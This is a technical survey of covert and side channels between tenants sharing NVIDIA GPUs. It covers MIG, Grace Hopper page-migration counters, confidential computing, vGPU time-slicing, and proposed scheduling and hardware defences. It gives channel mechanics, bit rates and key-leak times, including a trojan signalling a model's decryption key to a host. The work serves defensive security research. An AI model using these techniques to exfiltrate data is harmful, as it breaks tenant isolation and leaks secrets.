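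The gap between GPU and CPU memory bandwidth is still a strong reason to move pages on Grace Blackwell. Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks*, measured 3,963 GB/s from the GPU's own memory and 304 GB/s from CPU memory. No known test shows whether MIG instances on Grace Blackwell share access counters.

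### The dispute with NVIDIA

NVIDIA said it did not treat the findings as a security issue because the side channels reveal only coarse information and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attacker and victim need not share a physical NVLink connection for the attack to work. They add that on a server with several GH200s, tenants could still delay each other through the driver.

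NVIDIA's point about NVLink would be a good answer to the attack in *NVBleed* (2025), which sent 70.59 kbit/s between separate GPUs, with 4.78% errors, by competing for the NVLink connections between them. An operator can prevent that attack by never giving different tenants GPUs connected by NVLink. The counter channel does not depend on a busy link, because its signal is whether the GPU has kept a counter.

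NVIDIA may instead have meant NVLink-C2C, the link between the CPU and GPU, which every MIG instance on a GH200 uses to reach CPU memory. On this reading, NVIDIA's answer implies that operators should not put tenants who distrust each other on the same GH200. That would prevent the attack but give up MIG as a security boundary on this chip.

Only the side channels are "coarse". They identify a program or estimate a length but do not recover any text, and the conference's reviewers said that recovering a model's input or output would have made the paper stronger. The covert channels can copy a key one bit at a time.

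It is less clear how many customers are exposed. The researchers had sole use of their test machines and do not name any cloud that rents instances of one GH200 to different customers. Zhang and colleagues placed several accounts on the same commercial A100 for their TLB attack.

### Defences and their costs

Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose that the hardware divide the counters between instances and that the driver prevent one instance's requests from delaying another's. They did not build either defence or estimate its overhead.

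Dividing the counters could make migration less effective. The 256 counters together cover 512 MB of CPU memory. If seven instances each got one set of 32, each instance could track only 64 MB. A program that kept accessing different parts of a larger area would often lose its counts before they reached the threshold of 256, and its pages would stay in the slower memory. NVIDIA could compensate by adding more counters, but only in a new chip.

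Even the full pool may be too small for some programs. *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture* (2025) tested repeated matrix multiplications on GH200s at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. When the three matrices totaled 24 MB, all of them moved to GPU memory. When they totaled 600 MB, one always stayed in CPU memory. The paper suggests that NVIDIA's software evaluates each multiplication separately and treats moving so much data as not worthwhile. Another possible explanation is that the program displaced its own counters.

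An operator could also turn automatic migration off, which would stop both covert channels in the form demonstrated. According to *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture*, this requires an administrator to unload part of the driver. The same paper found that migration does not work if the operating system uses 4 KB pages instead of the 64 KB that NVIDIA recommends. With migration off, a receiver might still detect a busy driver by timing other requests, such as memory allocations.

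The slowdown from turning migration off depends on the software. PARSEC, a physics program, took 470 seconds with automatic migration but 220 seconds when a software library selected which data to move. Programs that manage their own data this way would lose little speed, but a program that relies on automatic migration could become much slower. One matrix multiplication took 9.0 milliseconds with its data in CPU memory and 0.37 milliseconds with the data in GPU memory, a 24-fold difference.

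A smaller change might close the driver channel. The driver could complete migrations at fixed intervals, long enough that the sender's requests never delayed the receiver's. Programs keep running while they wait for a page, so the main drawback would be some extra slow reads. The counter channel would stay open because the receiver could still see whether its page had moved. Nobody is known to have tested this change.

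Operators could also watch for suspicious activity. Existing detectors use performance counters that MIG keeps separate for each instance, so they would probably miss an attacker in another instance. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest monitoring the whole GPU from the host instead. The receiver uses a new page for every bit, so a long message would cause steady migrations that the driver could detect. However, a 256-bit key needs only 256 pages, or 16 MB, which an ordinary program might easily move when it starts.

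## Does GPU confidential computing stop covert channels?

GPU confidential computing prevents covert channels between tenants on one GPU, but only because NVIDIA restricts support to GPUs assigned to a single virtual machine. Encryption alone would not prevent them, because it hides the contents of a tenant's transfers but not the timing and delays that a covert channel uses.

### How a GPU joins a confidential virtual machine

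A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a virtual machine whose memory the CPU protects from the host's operator. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts each CVM's memory with a separate key, so an operator who copies that memory gets only ciphertext.

A GPU is initially outside this protection and cannot access the CVM's private memory. Red Hat (2026) lists four conditions for including it: the GPU must support confidential computing, the operator must turn that mode on, the CVM and GPU must secure their communication, and the CVM must verify the GPU before using it.

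Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how this works on Hopper and Blackwell. The operator selects the mode and resets the GPU, which checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware as it starts. The driver inside the CVM and the firmware inside the GPU then perform a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets them agree on a secret key even if others can read the connection.

The GPU next performs attestation, in which it proves what it is and what firmware it runs. NVIDIA burns a unique, secret identity key into each GPU during manufacturing. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign a report. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the process on an H100. The report contains 64 records, each with a cryptographic hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. Software in the CVM verifies the GPU's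 certificates, checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values.

CUDA programs can run only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* recommends that the owner of a model also wait until then to send the key that decrypts it.

### How data reaches the GPU

Even after attestation, the GPU normally cannot read the CVM's private memory. The CVM encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer, which is memory that both the host and GPU can access. A GPU copy engine fetches the ciphertext, decrypts it and writes the result to a protected region of GPU memory. Results return by the reverse path. Kernels that use the protected region cannot access memory outside it.

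AES-GCM, with 256-bit keys, encrypts the data and gives each message a tag that exposes any change. Both sides also count their messages and use the count in the encryption, so identical messages look different and the host cannot replay an old one. Gu, Valdez and colleagues found 44 separate keys on the H100, 32 of which protect transfers through the copy engines.

A newer design encrypts the PCIe link. Once the CVM accepts the GPU as a trusted device, the GPU can access the CVM's private memory without a bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur list this as an option for Blackwell with a compatible CPU. But Gu, Valdez and colleagues, citing NVIDIA's release notes for driver 590, report that both Hopper and Blackwell are still limited to bounce buffers. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, released in February 2026.

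The mode also blocks most access to the GPU's control registers, many of which a host administrator can normally read over PCIe. Gu, Valdez and colleagues scanned the H100's 16 MB register space, which took about 4.2 million reads. The share of reads that returned a value fell from 7.94% with the mode off to 0.02% (1,042 reads) with it on, and almost all the others returned zero. They could not determine whether the remaining values reveal anything sensitive, because NVIDIA does not document most of the registers.

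Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the mode disables the debugging port and the performance counters, and limits remote management to basic information about the card's health. A developer version of the mode leaves the counters on, but a tenant can detect it because a GPU running it fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes (August 2025).

### A hostile host and two cooperating tenants

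NVIDIA designed GPU confidential computing to protect a tenant from an attacker on the host, who may control the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) or attach a device to the PCIe bus to record its traffic. Covert channels between tenants involve a different attacker.

| | Confidential computing | Covert channel between tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | the host's operator, or someone who has taken over the host | a program in one tenant's workload and a cooperating program run by another tenant |
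| Attacker's access | control of the host | ordinary user privileges |
| Software inside the CVM | trusted | includes the sender |
| Operator | not trusted | trusted to isolate tenants |
| Attacker's aim | to read or change a tenant's data | to pass on data that the sender already has |

Attestation does not solve the second problem. Suppose a company installs a machine-learning framework that contains a trojan. Every check succeeds because the GPU is genuine and the CVM runs exactly the software the company chose. The company then sends the key for its private model to a machine already running the trojan. In its overview of Confidential Containers, a system for running Kubernetes workloads in CVMs, NVIDIA warns that confidential computing does not protect against threats inside the CVM.

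### Why encryption does not hide timing

AES-GCM ciphertext is the same length as the original data, plus a fixed-size tag. An observer on the PCIe bus cannot read a transfer but can see when it starts and how much data it contains. A program could therefore send a bit by choosing between a short copy and a long one. To prevent this, the CVM would have to send equal amounts of data at fixed intervals, even when there was nothing to send. That would waste bandwidth, and NVIDIA's description of the mode does not mention any such measure.

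Encryption matters even less inside the GPU, where the SMs compute on decrypted data. Their loads presumably use the same caches and TLBs as when confidential computing is off, and a load that misses the L2 still waits for DRAM. If two tenants shared a confidential GPU, encrypting their transfers would not prevent contention between them. This is an inference from the design, since no one outside NVIDIA is known to have tested two tenants on such a GPU.

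Confidential computing mode interferes with one way of measuring time, but programs still have other clocks. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its *Secure AI Operations Guide* that CUDA's function for timing events is inaccurate in this mode and advises against using it. According to NVIDIA, FlashInfer, a library of kernels for language models, now uses the GPU's global timer instead to find the fastest kernel. A receiver could use the same timer, timing many loads together if the timer is too coarse to measure one. NVIDIA's list of unsupported features also does not include the cycle counter that earlier attacks used.

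Disabling the performance counters removes another source of information, but this adds little protection between tenants because ordinary users cannot read those counters by default.

### What the host can still observe

Gu, Valdez and colleagues also examined how well the mode hides a CVM's activity from the host. They assigned one H100 to a CVM on an AMD server, modified the driver inside the CVM to record its messages, and inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor. They found six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU.

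| Traffic | What the host can observe |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU's control processor | message headers and positions in the queue, but not the commands themselves |
| Small memory transfers by that processor | timing that depends on the size of the transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | a pointer that moves whenever a fault occurs |
| Unified memory operations | queue and completion signals of the channel that sets them up |
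| Erasing freed memory | the erase commands and completion signals |
| CUDA's own copies and kernel launches | unknown |

The driver's commands leak the most information. Their contents are encrypted, but each header shows how many queue entries the command occupies. When a command occupies more than one entry, the host can often work out its type. The host can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip commands, repeat them, or execute them in the wrong order.

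The timing leak is less precise. The researchers recorded 4,394 small transfers during the life of a CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because sending the request took up most of it, while 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer. An observer could tell a large transfer from a small one but could not determine the exact size of a small one.

None of these leaks revealed a model or a prompt. But the last row of the table covers the most sensitive traffic, including model weights and kernel launches. The researchers could not assess that traffic because NVIDIA has not published the source code for that part of CUDA. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and either making response times constant or adding noise to them.

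The findings matter for covert channels because the host can be the receiver. A trojan inside a CVM with no network access could trigger driver commands in a pattern, and the host could read the pattern from the headers. Fixing the headers would not stop the trojan from signaling to the host, since the host could also watch ordinary transfers on the PCIe bus. Nobody is known to have measured this channel's capacity. It could well be higher than that of a PCIe channel between two tenants, because the host can observe the sender's traffic directly, while a tenant has to infer it from delays in its own transfers.

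This risk applies to one of the main uses NVIDIA promotes. With Confidential Containers, a company can run its private model in a customer's data centre without exposing the weights to the customer's administrators. The encryption protects the weights only if no software inside the CVM secretly passes data to the customer. Even a slow channel could leak the model's decryption key, and the customer may already have the encrypted file.

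### Can operators combine it with MIG?

NVIDIA currently documents no supported configuration that combines confidential computing with MIG. However, on its MIG product page, NVIDIA advertises up to seven "secure tenants" on Blackwell and describes MIG instances on Hopper and Blackwell as isolated by confidential computing. The page is undated, and NVIDIA labels its specifications as preliminary.

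NVIDIA's technical documents are more reliable. The *Secure AI Operations Guide*, first released in November 2025, lists both MIG and MPS as unsupported with confidential computing. An undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *MIG + Confidential Computing*, agrees about MIG. A user who had MIG working could not enable it after switching on confidential computing, and the reply was that the combination "is not currently supported".

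Later documents do not list support for using MIG with confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the first general release of its Confidential Containers design list only pass-through, in which one virtual machine gets one or more whole GPUs. A draft of the *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0 adds the B300, again only with pass-through. That version supports Ubuntu 26.04, so the draft probably dates from April 2026 or later. NVIDIA's software for managing MIG runs only on servers set up for ordinary containers. If NVIDIA adds support, operators should be able to confirm it in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which covers the permitted combinations of GPU, firmware, driver and mode.

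NVIDIA planned to combine the two features, as its 2023 white paper showed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues also cite a 2023 NVIDIA patent application on confidential computing with multiple instances. In another forum thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, one user thought the hardware might support the combination but had not tried it.

The product page probably describes what NVIDIA built the hardware to do, while the technical documents describe what its software supports. NVIDIA's documents have conflicted in this way before. The August 2025 white paper describes confidential computing across several Blackwell GPUs as currently supported, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list support for only one Blackwell GPU per CVM and describe the limit as temporary. NVIDIA added support for several B200s in the later Confidential Containers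 release.

Rubin does not appear to change the situation yet. On its confidential computing page, NVIDIA calls Rubin the third generation of the technology and describes protection across a rack of 72 GPUs, but does not mention MIG. The hardware list in NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* for Confidential Containers also omits Rubin.

The missing support makes it hard to check NVIDIA's reported claim that it mitigated cache side channels. *Behind Bars* had to run its barrier attack with confidential mode off, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested the mode only on a whole GPU. Neither team could test two confidential tenants on separate instances, which is the case that matters most for the claim. The extra protections between instances that NVIDIA mentioned in 2023 might block the barrier signal, or they might only prevent one tenant from reading another's memory.

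### What pass-through closes

The supported configurations all use pass-through. The table combines the Confidential Containers releases with NVIDIA's descriptions of how the GPUs communicate over NVLink.

| GPU | One GPU per CVM | Several GPUs in one CVM | NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | yes | yes, all eight in the server | not encrypted |
| B200 | yes | yes, up to eight | encrypted |
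| B300 (draft release) | yes | yes, up to eight | encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 | yes | no | not applicable |

Pass-through closes every channel that requires two tenants to use the same GPU at the same time. The tenants no longer share a TLB, an L2 cache, copy engines or a power limit, so closing these channels does not depend on how well NVIDIA isolates those parts.

An operator can close the same channels without encryption by assigning a whole GPU to an ordinary virtual machine. Confidential computing adds protection from the host, which customers may want for other reasons.

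Two tenants may still use the same GPU one after the other. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode makes it hard for the first to leave a message for the second, because the GPU must reset and erase its memory before it can set up keys with a new CVM. The reset should also clear the caches, TLBs and access counters, although NVIDIA's documents mention only memory and keys. The first tenant might still leave the card warm, but the second would learn very little from its temperature.

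### Programs inside one CVM

One CVM can still run several programs that should not communicate. A company might process confidential records with one program and run a customer's code with another in the same CVM. Confidential computing treats everything inside the CVM as trusted, so it does not separate these programs.

The programs can sometimes exchange data without a covert channel. For example, NVIDIA supports CUDA's inter-process communication in single-GPU mode. The company would first have to block this and other ordinary routes, such as shared files.

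GPU confidential computing mode does not support MPS or MIG, so separate processes should have to take turns on the GPU's SMs. This removes channels that need both programs to run kernels at the same time, such as the 44 Mbit/s channel through the load/store unit. But a program can still change the contents of a cache or TLB before its turn ends. Nayak and colleagues' TLB channel on the older 1080 Ti worked without MPS at about a fortieth of its usual speed, or roughly 2 kbit/s, which is enough to send a 256-bit key in about an eighth of a second.

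Nobody is known to have tried to build a covert channel between programs sharing a GPU inside a confidential virtual machine. In confidential mode, the GPU may clear more of its state when it switches processes than it normally does, but NVIDIA does not list that as a protection. The programs could also signal by varying how long they keep the GPU busy, because each has to wait for the other.

It is safer to give each program its own CVM and its own GPU. Confidential Containers makes this fairly simple because it puts each pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes manages together, in a separate virtual machine. According to Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU*, the single-GPU mode gives each pod one physical GPU. Containers in the same pod still share a CVM, so the company has to put the two programs in different pods.

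### Separate CVMs on one server

Tenants with separate GPUs may still share a server. In August 2025, NVIDIA added support for several CVMs on one server, each with its own GPU. NVIDIA's later documents conflict on whether Confidential Containers allows this. In the *Release Notes*, only multi-GPU mode requires a single CVM to have all the server's GPUs, but *Supported Platforms* applies this rule to single-GPU mode too. That makes little sense for a server with eight GPUs, so it is probably a mistake.

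If several CVMs share a server, their GPUs' transfers may pass through the same PCIe switch and memory controllers. An encrypted transfer occupies this hardware just as an unencrypted one does. However, NVIDIA notes that encryption slows transfers from the CPU to the GPU, so a sender may find it harder to fill a shared link.

The closest experiment is Song and colleagues' 20 bit/s channel between two GPUs, but they did not test it in confidential mode. The channel's signal depended on transfers that touched many pages of CPU memory, so bounce buffers might weaken it. If the driver reuses a small staging area, the GPU touches few pages however much data the sender copies. PCIe link encryption would remove this accidental benefit because the GPU would again read directly from the tenant's own pages.

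Turning off IOMMU translation removed the signal in that experiment, but it is not a practical defence here because CVMs rely on the IOMMU to restrict which memory a GPU can access.

NVLink should not connect two confidential tenants in the supported configurations. In single-GPU mode, GPUs cannot communicate with each other directly. In multi-GPU mode, one CVM has all the GPUs in the server. Hopper's unencrypted NVLink traffic is therefore exposed to someone with physical access to the server but not to another tenant. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, but encryption would not stop the kind of NVLink contention that *NVBleed* used.

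This could become a problem on Rubin, where NVLink connects 72 GPUs in a rack. It is unclear whether operators will be able to divide a confidential rack between tenants. If they can, the tenants might share NVLink switches, and the operator would need to know whether heavy traffic from one tenant can delay another's.

Two CVMs on one server may not need the GPUs for a covert channel, because they can also share the CPU's caches and memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues cite several published attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP, including cache attacks on TDX. The simplest way to avoid all of these shared paths is to give a tenant the whole server. NVIDIA now offers a version of confidential computing for this case, called Confidential Bare Metal, in which a model's owner operates a dedicated machine without having to trust the infrastructure provider.

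## Can scheduling close what partitioning leaves open?

MIG divides a GPU in space but leaves several paths between instances. A scheduler controls when and where each program runs, so it might close some of these paths. Researchers have proposed making tenants take turns, keeping them on different SMs, and serving their requests at a rate that doesn't depend on demand. Most of this work predates the barrier and driver channels, and the researchers tested none of their proposals against either.

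### Taking turns

When tenants take turns on the compute units, a sender cannot slow a receiver by competing for an SM or a memory controller. *LockedDown* (Side, Yao and Zhang, 2022) reports this benefit on two GPUs shared between virtual machines with vGPU, where none of the covert channels from 2017 worked between the machines.

However, the GPU does not necessarily clear its caches and TLBs when it switches tenants. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) used leftover TLB entries to spy on another virtual machine. They divided an A10, a GPU that clouds often use with vGPU, into three virtual GPUs with 8 GB each. The attacker's program filled the last-level TLB with its own translations and waited for its turn to end. The victim then ran and displaced some of those translations. On its next turn, the attacker's program timed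 its reads to estimate how many translations it had lost from each of the TLB's 256 sets.

The attacker needed about 105 microseconds per turn to check and refill the TLB, while even the shortest turn lasted about 1 millisecond. Filling the TLB in the first place was harder. With CUDA's usual 2 MB pages, it would take 64 GB of memory, and vGPU disables the unified memory that earlier attacks used to get smaller pages. Jin and colleagues instead allocated memory through a graphics interface, which uses 64 KB pages. Operators cannot easily remove that interface, because virtual desktops and cloud games depend on it.

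In one test, the attacker guessed which of 100 websites the victim was opening. A classifier trained on one virtual machine was right 91% of the time on another, but only 45% of the time for two of the sites. In the other test, the attacker worked out where the victim was hiding in the game Counter-Strike 2, picking the right spot out of six on all four maps. However, the victim hid in only one place on each map.

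A covert sender would have an easier job than this attacker because it could choose which translations to displace. Each round of the attack took about 3 milliseconds, so a sender that transmitted one bit per round could send a 256-bit key in under a second. This is a rough estimate, since Jin and colleagues built only side channels.

NVIDIA decided that the issue was not a bug and lifted its embargo in March 2025. It also told the researchers that newer architectures would have better TLB isolation. That statement is consistent with NVIDIA's reported claim about Hopper, but it is not a test result.

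### Clearing the GPU between turns

Jin and colleagues say the most direct way to stop their attack on existing GPUs is for the vGPU software to empty the TLB at the end of every turn. Only NVIDIA could add this, because the software is closed-source. The researchers expect a significant slowdown, since each program would have to reload its translations every time it resumed, but they did not build or time the defence.

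Their other measurements suggest that the slowdown might be tolerable. Turns on the A10 typically lasted about 2.2 milliseconds. The attacker took 105 microseconds to test and refill the entire last-level TLB, about 5% of a turn. An ordinary program might lose more or less time, depending on how many pages it uses and whether it can do other work while it waits for translations.

Flushing the TLB would not clear the L2 cache, but the hardware can already flush that too, as Gu and colleagues found when a program destroyed a CUDA context. Wang and Oswald list 50 MB of L2 cache for the H100. At the 3.4 TB/s that Schieffer and colleagues measured on Grace Hopper's GPU, refilling 50 MB would take about 15 microseconds, less than 1% of a 2.2-millisecond turn. Longer turns would reduce the share of time lost to both flushes, but tenants would wait longer for the GPU.

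The flush would also have to take a fixed amount of time. The cache must write modified data back to memory before discarding it, so a sender could lengthen an ordinary flush by modifying more data, and the next tenant might detect the delay.

### The length of a turn

Even a perfect flush would not hide how long each tenant runs. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary time-slicing on three consumer GPUs. A program could run for about 2 milliseconds per turn, but its turn ended early if it ran out of work. The attacker timed an empty loop too long to finish in one turn, so the measured time included one of the victim's turns.

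The attacker could tell from the pattern of turn lengths which of 20 image-recognition networks the victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4%. It could also tell which of 200 websites a browser was opening, and was right 92% of the time. Other programs running on the GPU made the attack less reliable. The F1 score for networks averaged 86% when the attacker had trained its classifier under the same load, but fell as low as 50% when the load had changed.

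A covert sender could use the same effect by alternating between long and short turns. At about 4 milliseconds per bit, sending a 256-bit key would take roughly a second. Kim and colleagues did not build such a channel or test vGPU.

They suggest giving every program turns of equal length, but did not test this either. vGPU already has two settings that do something similar. "Equal share" divides time equally between the virtual GPUs that are switched on, while "fixed share" gives each one a constant portion based on the maximum number the GPU can hold. Jin and colleagues measured the turns on their A10 and found that the lengths varied widely under the default setting, "best effort", but hardly at all under the other two. They saw similarly wide variation on Microsoft Azure and Vultr, and concluded that both clouds use the default.

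Fixed share is the safer setting, because under equal share a tenant could still signal very slowly by starting and stopping its virtual machine, which changes the other tenants' shares. But fixed share wastes compute time. On an A10 divided three ways, a busy tenant gets a third of the time even when the other two are idle, whereas under best effort it could run up to three times as fast. Fixed turns also do not protect against state left in the TLB, so an operator would need both defences.

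### Transfers that do not wait their turn

Side and colleagues explain that vGPU schedules the compute units but lets several virtual machines use the copy engines at once, so tenants' data transfers can overlap. Their sender and receiver ran in separate virtual machines and signalled through contention for the PCIe link. The capacities and key times in the table are calculated from their rates and errors.

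| GPU | Other virtual machines | Raw rate | Error | Capacity | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadro RTX 6000 | none active | 64 kbit/s | 0.9% | 59 kbit/s | 4 milliseconds |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | three training neural networks | 60 kbit/s | 3.9% | 46 kbit/s | 6 milliseconds |
| V100 | none active | 20 kbit/s | 0.3% | 19 kbit/s | 13 milliseconds |
| V100 | three training neural networks | 18 kbit/s | 4.1% | 14 kbit/s | 19 milliseconds |

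The fastest of these has about eleven times the capacity of the PCIe channel that Miao and colleagues later built between MIG instances. The designs and GPUs differ, so the comparison does not show that vGPU leaks more than MIG, but taking turns clearly did not close the channel.

Jin and colleagues write that time-sharing rules out attacks through PCIe contention because programs in different virtual machines never run in parallel. That is true of kernels, but in the earlier experiment transfers from different virtual machines did overlap. NVIDIA may have changed vGPU since 2022, but without a new test it is safer to assume that the PCIe channel still works.

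### Choosing where programs run

A scheduler can also let tenants run at the same time but keep them on different SMs. How far apart they need to be depends on the wiring between the SMs and the L2 cache. *Network-on-Chip Microarchitecture-based Covert Channel in GPUs* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2021) mapped that wiring on a V100.

The researchers found that two neighbouring SMs share one connection to the rest of the chip. When both wrote to memory continuously, each took twice as long as it did alone. Writes from an SM in a different pair did not slow either one. The researchers used all 40 pairs at once to build a covert channel that carried about 24 Mbit/s with almost no errors.

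Keeping tenants in different pairs would close that channel but leave another open. The pairs in a GPC, up to seven on this chip, share a second, wider connection. Reads slowed noticeably once four pairs were active, and with all seven active they took 2.14 times as long. A channel through these wider connections carried nearly 4 Mbit/s, with an error rate of about 3%. Tenants therefore need separate GPCs, which MIG already gives them. Ahn and colleagues warn that both channels would still work between two programs in the same MIG instance.

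*TLB-pilot* (Di, Hu and colleagues, 2022) defends against TLB attacks with a scheduler that binds the thread blocks of different kernels to separate groups of SMs. This can keep the kernels from sharing any TLB that serves only one group. But on the A30 and A100, a single last-level TLB serves every SM, so no choice of SMs would have stopped the channel that Zhang and colleagues built between MIG instances.

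Permanent separation can leave SMs idle when one tenant has little work. *GPUGuard* (2019) describes a way to separate programs only when they seem to be attacking. If a decision-tree classifier detects suspicious contention, the GPU puts the programs into separate security domains; otherwise they share the hardware freely. The design appears to come from simulation, since the paper's references include a GPU simulator and chip-design tools.

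In its tests, the detector caught every attack but raised false alarms 8.5% of the time. Isolation slowed programs by 8% to 23% during an attack and did not slow them when the detector found none. Even with isolation active, programs ran 69% to 96% faster than when they took turns, which suggests that strict turn-taking as a defence can slow programs considerably.

Like the TLB monitor that Zhang and colleagues built, the detector might react only after a fast sender has finished, and a slow sender might never trigger it. Ahn and colleagues add that defences for hardware inside an SM do not apply to their channel, because its sender and receiver never share an SM. The attack in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* would also be hard for the detector to catch, because its empty loop causes hardly any contention.

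### Dividing the memory system in software

Tenants on separate SMs can still share the L2 cache and memory channels. In principle, the driver could divide these too by giving each tenant physical pages that map to different parts of the hardware, but it would need to know how addresses map to cache sets. According to Jin and colleagues, this mapping is highly non-linear in NVIDIA's caches and has resisted reverse engineering. That makes the approach difficult for anyone outside NVIDIA. It also would not protect the PCIe link to the host. Side and colleagues point out that an earlier defence that partitioned cache and memory has no effect on PCIe contention.

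Making GPU sharing more efficient can conflict with security. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) found that contention for the last-level TLB seriously slows some programs under MIG. Each TLB entry can hold several translations, but interference between tenants leaves much of that space unused. The paper proposes a TLB that shares the space more effectively. This could make programs faster, and fewer evictions might even weaken a covert channel's signal. But tenants would still share the TLB, and a cooperating sender could look for access patterns that fill it. A design meant to block covert channels would give each tenant its own entries, even if some stayed empty.

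MASK, an earlier scheme that the same paper describes, issues tokens to limit how many warps can use the shared TLB. As a result, programs displace each other's translations less often. MASK would help against covert channels only if one tenant's supply of tokens did not depend on another tenant's activity.

### Serving requests at a fixed pace

Contention carries a signal because the hardware gives unused capacity to any SM that requests it. Where two SMs share a connection, a circuit called an arbiter selects which request goes next. An ordinary arbiter alternates between the SMs when both have requests, but if only one does, that SM gets every turn. A receiver on one SM therefore gets the connection's full bandwidth, B, while the sender on the other is silent, and B/2 while the sender is busy.

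Ahn and colleagues propose an arbiter that alternates between two SMs even when one has nothing to send. The receiver always gets B/2, so the sender cannot change the receiver's speed. They tested this in GPGPU-Sim, a GPU simulator, using a model similar to the V100. One SM's running time stayed constant however much traffic the other produced.

They also considered arbiters that share bandwidth fairly but still respond to demand. One grouped all the requests from a warp and alternated between groups, but in simulation it leaked much as the ordinary arbiter did. An arbiter could instead serve the oldest request first, but requests from the sender and receiver can have similar ages, so they would still delay each other. Even a perfectly fair arbiter can leak if one program's share of the bandwidth depends on what the other does.

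The strict arbiter halves the bandwidth available to an SM whose neighbour is idle. In simulation, compute-heavy programs hardly slowed down, but memory-heavy ones lost up to 60% of their performance. The operator could reduce this waste by reserving turns for each tenant instead of each SM, so that one tenant's SMs could use each other's spare turns. Both versions need new hardware, and the per-tenant arbiter would also have to know which tenant sent each request.

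Random service is an alternative to fixed service. Jin and colleagues mention a TLB design that loads translations partly at random, so its contents reveal less about what a program accessed. Kim and colleagues suggest varying the maximum length of a turn so an attacker cannot rely on a known limit. NVIDIA's DRIVE OS, which runs on its Tegra chips, already supports three maximum lengths. Nayak and colleagues suggested making clocks less precise, but Ahn and colleagues note that a sender and receiver could synchronise in other ways.

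Randomness only lowers the channel's rate when the sender is cooperating. Suppose an operator added enough noise to the 64 kbit/s PCIe channel to flip a quarter of its bits. Its capacity would be 1 − H(0.25), or about 19% of the raw rate. That would still be 12 kbit/s, enough to send a 256-bit key in about 21 milliseconds.

### What would reach the channels found under MIG?

The table applies each approach to the channels researchers have demonstrated between MIG instances. Taking turns here means tenants share an undivided GPU instead of using MIG. The results for fixed service assume that engineers extend it to each resource, which would require new hardware or software.

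| Channel | Taking turns | Taking turns and flushing | Separate SMs | Fixed service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-level TLB | open | closed | open on the A30 and A100 | open unless the TLB is divided |
| Memory barriers | probably closed | probably closed | open | could close it |
| PCIe link | open | open | open | could close it |
| Page-migration counters | open | closed if the flush clears them | open | open unless the counters are divided |
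| Delays in the driver | probably open | probably open | open | could close it |

Scheduling tenants on separate SMs would close none of these channels, because MIG instances already have separate SMs. Having tenants take turns on the GPU should close the barrier channel, since a sender's barriers would finish before the receiver ran. But tenants could then no longer run side by side, which is the main reason to use MIG. With seven busy tenants and turns of 2.2 milliseconds, each would wait about 13 milliseconds between turns. To hide the barriers while tenants run side by side, the L2 cache would have to reserve the same amount of time for other instances' barriers whether or not they issued any.

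An operator could close the PCIe channel by making transfers take turns as well. With three tenants, even a tiny copy might then have to wait more than 4 milliseconds. The fixed shares of bandwidth that Miao and colleagues suggested would avoid that delay.

The migration counters on Grace Hopper keep their contents between turns, as a cache does. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the driver already clears them when a process starts on an idle GPU, so NVIDIA might be able to clear them at every switch. A program that needs more than one turn to reach the migration threshold would then restart its count each turn, and its data could stay in slower memory.

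The GPU scheduler has the least control over the driver channel, because the delays arise on the CPU. A sender could leave requests in the driver's queue that are still there when the receiver's turn begins. Changing the driver to handle each tenant's requests on a fixed timetable could remove the signal, but no GPU scheduling policy would make that change.

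## What does stronger isolation cost when serving AI models?

An operator who does not trust the boundaries between MIG instances can give each tenant a whole GPU, with or without confidential mode. For a tenant with a small model, a whole GPU can cost up to seven times as much as an instance, and most of it sits idle. Confidential mode usually adds much less to the bill. It reduces the throughput of well-tuned software by a few percent, though software not adapted to it can lose more than a third.

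### What MIG leaves idle

MIG also leaves part of the GPU idle when it is split into seven equal instances. NVIDIA defines SM slices as covering only the SMs available in MIG mode, which can be fewer than the GPU has. If a GPU has N SMs and each of the seven smallest instances gets s, N − 7s stay idle.

| GPU | SMs on the GPU | SMs per smallest instance | SMs in seven instances | Idle SMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
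| A100 | 108 | 14 | 98 | 10 (9%) |
| H100 PCIe | 114 | 14 | 98 | 16 (14%) |
| H100 SXM | 132 | 16 | 112 | 20 (15%) |
| B300 | 148 | 18 | 126 | 22 (15%) |

The A100 instance size comes from Red Hat's *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)*, the H100 PCIe and B300 sizes from Scaleway's *How to use the NVIDIA MIG technology on GPU Instances*, and the H100 SXM size from *nvidia-smi*, a page of notes on NVIDIA's command-line tool. Some SMs sit idle, probably because some GPCs on a chip have more working SMs than others, while all instances of a profile must be the same size.

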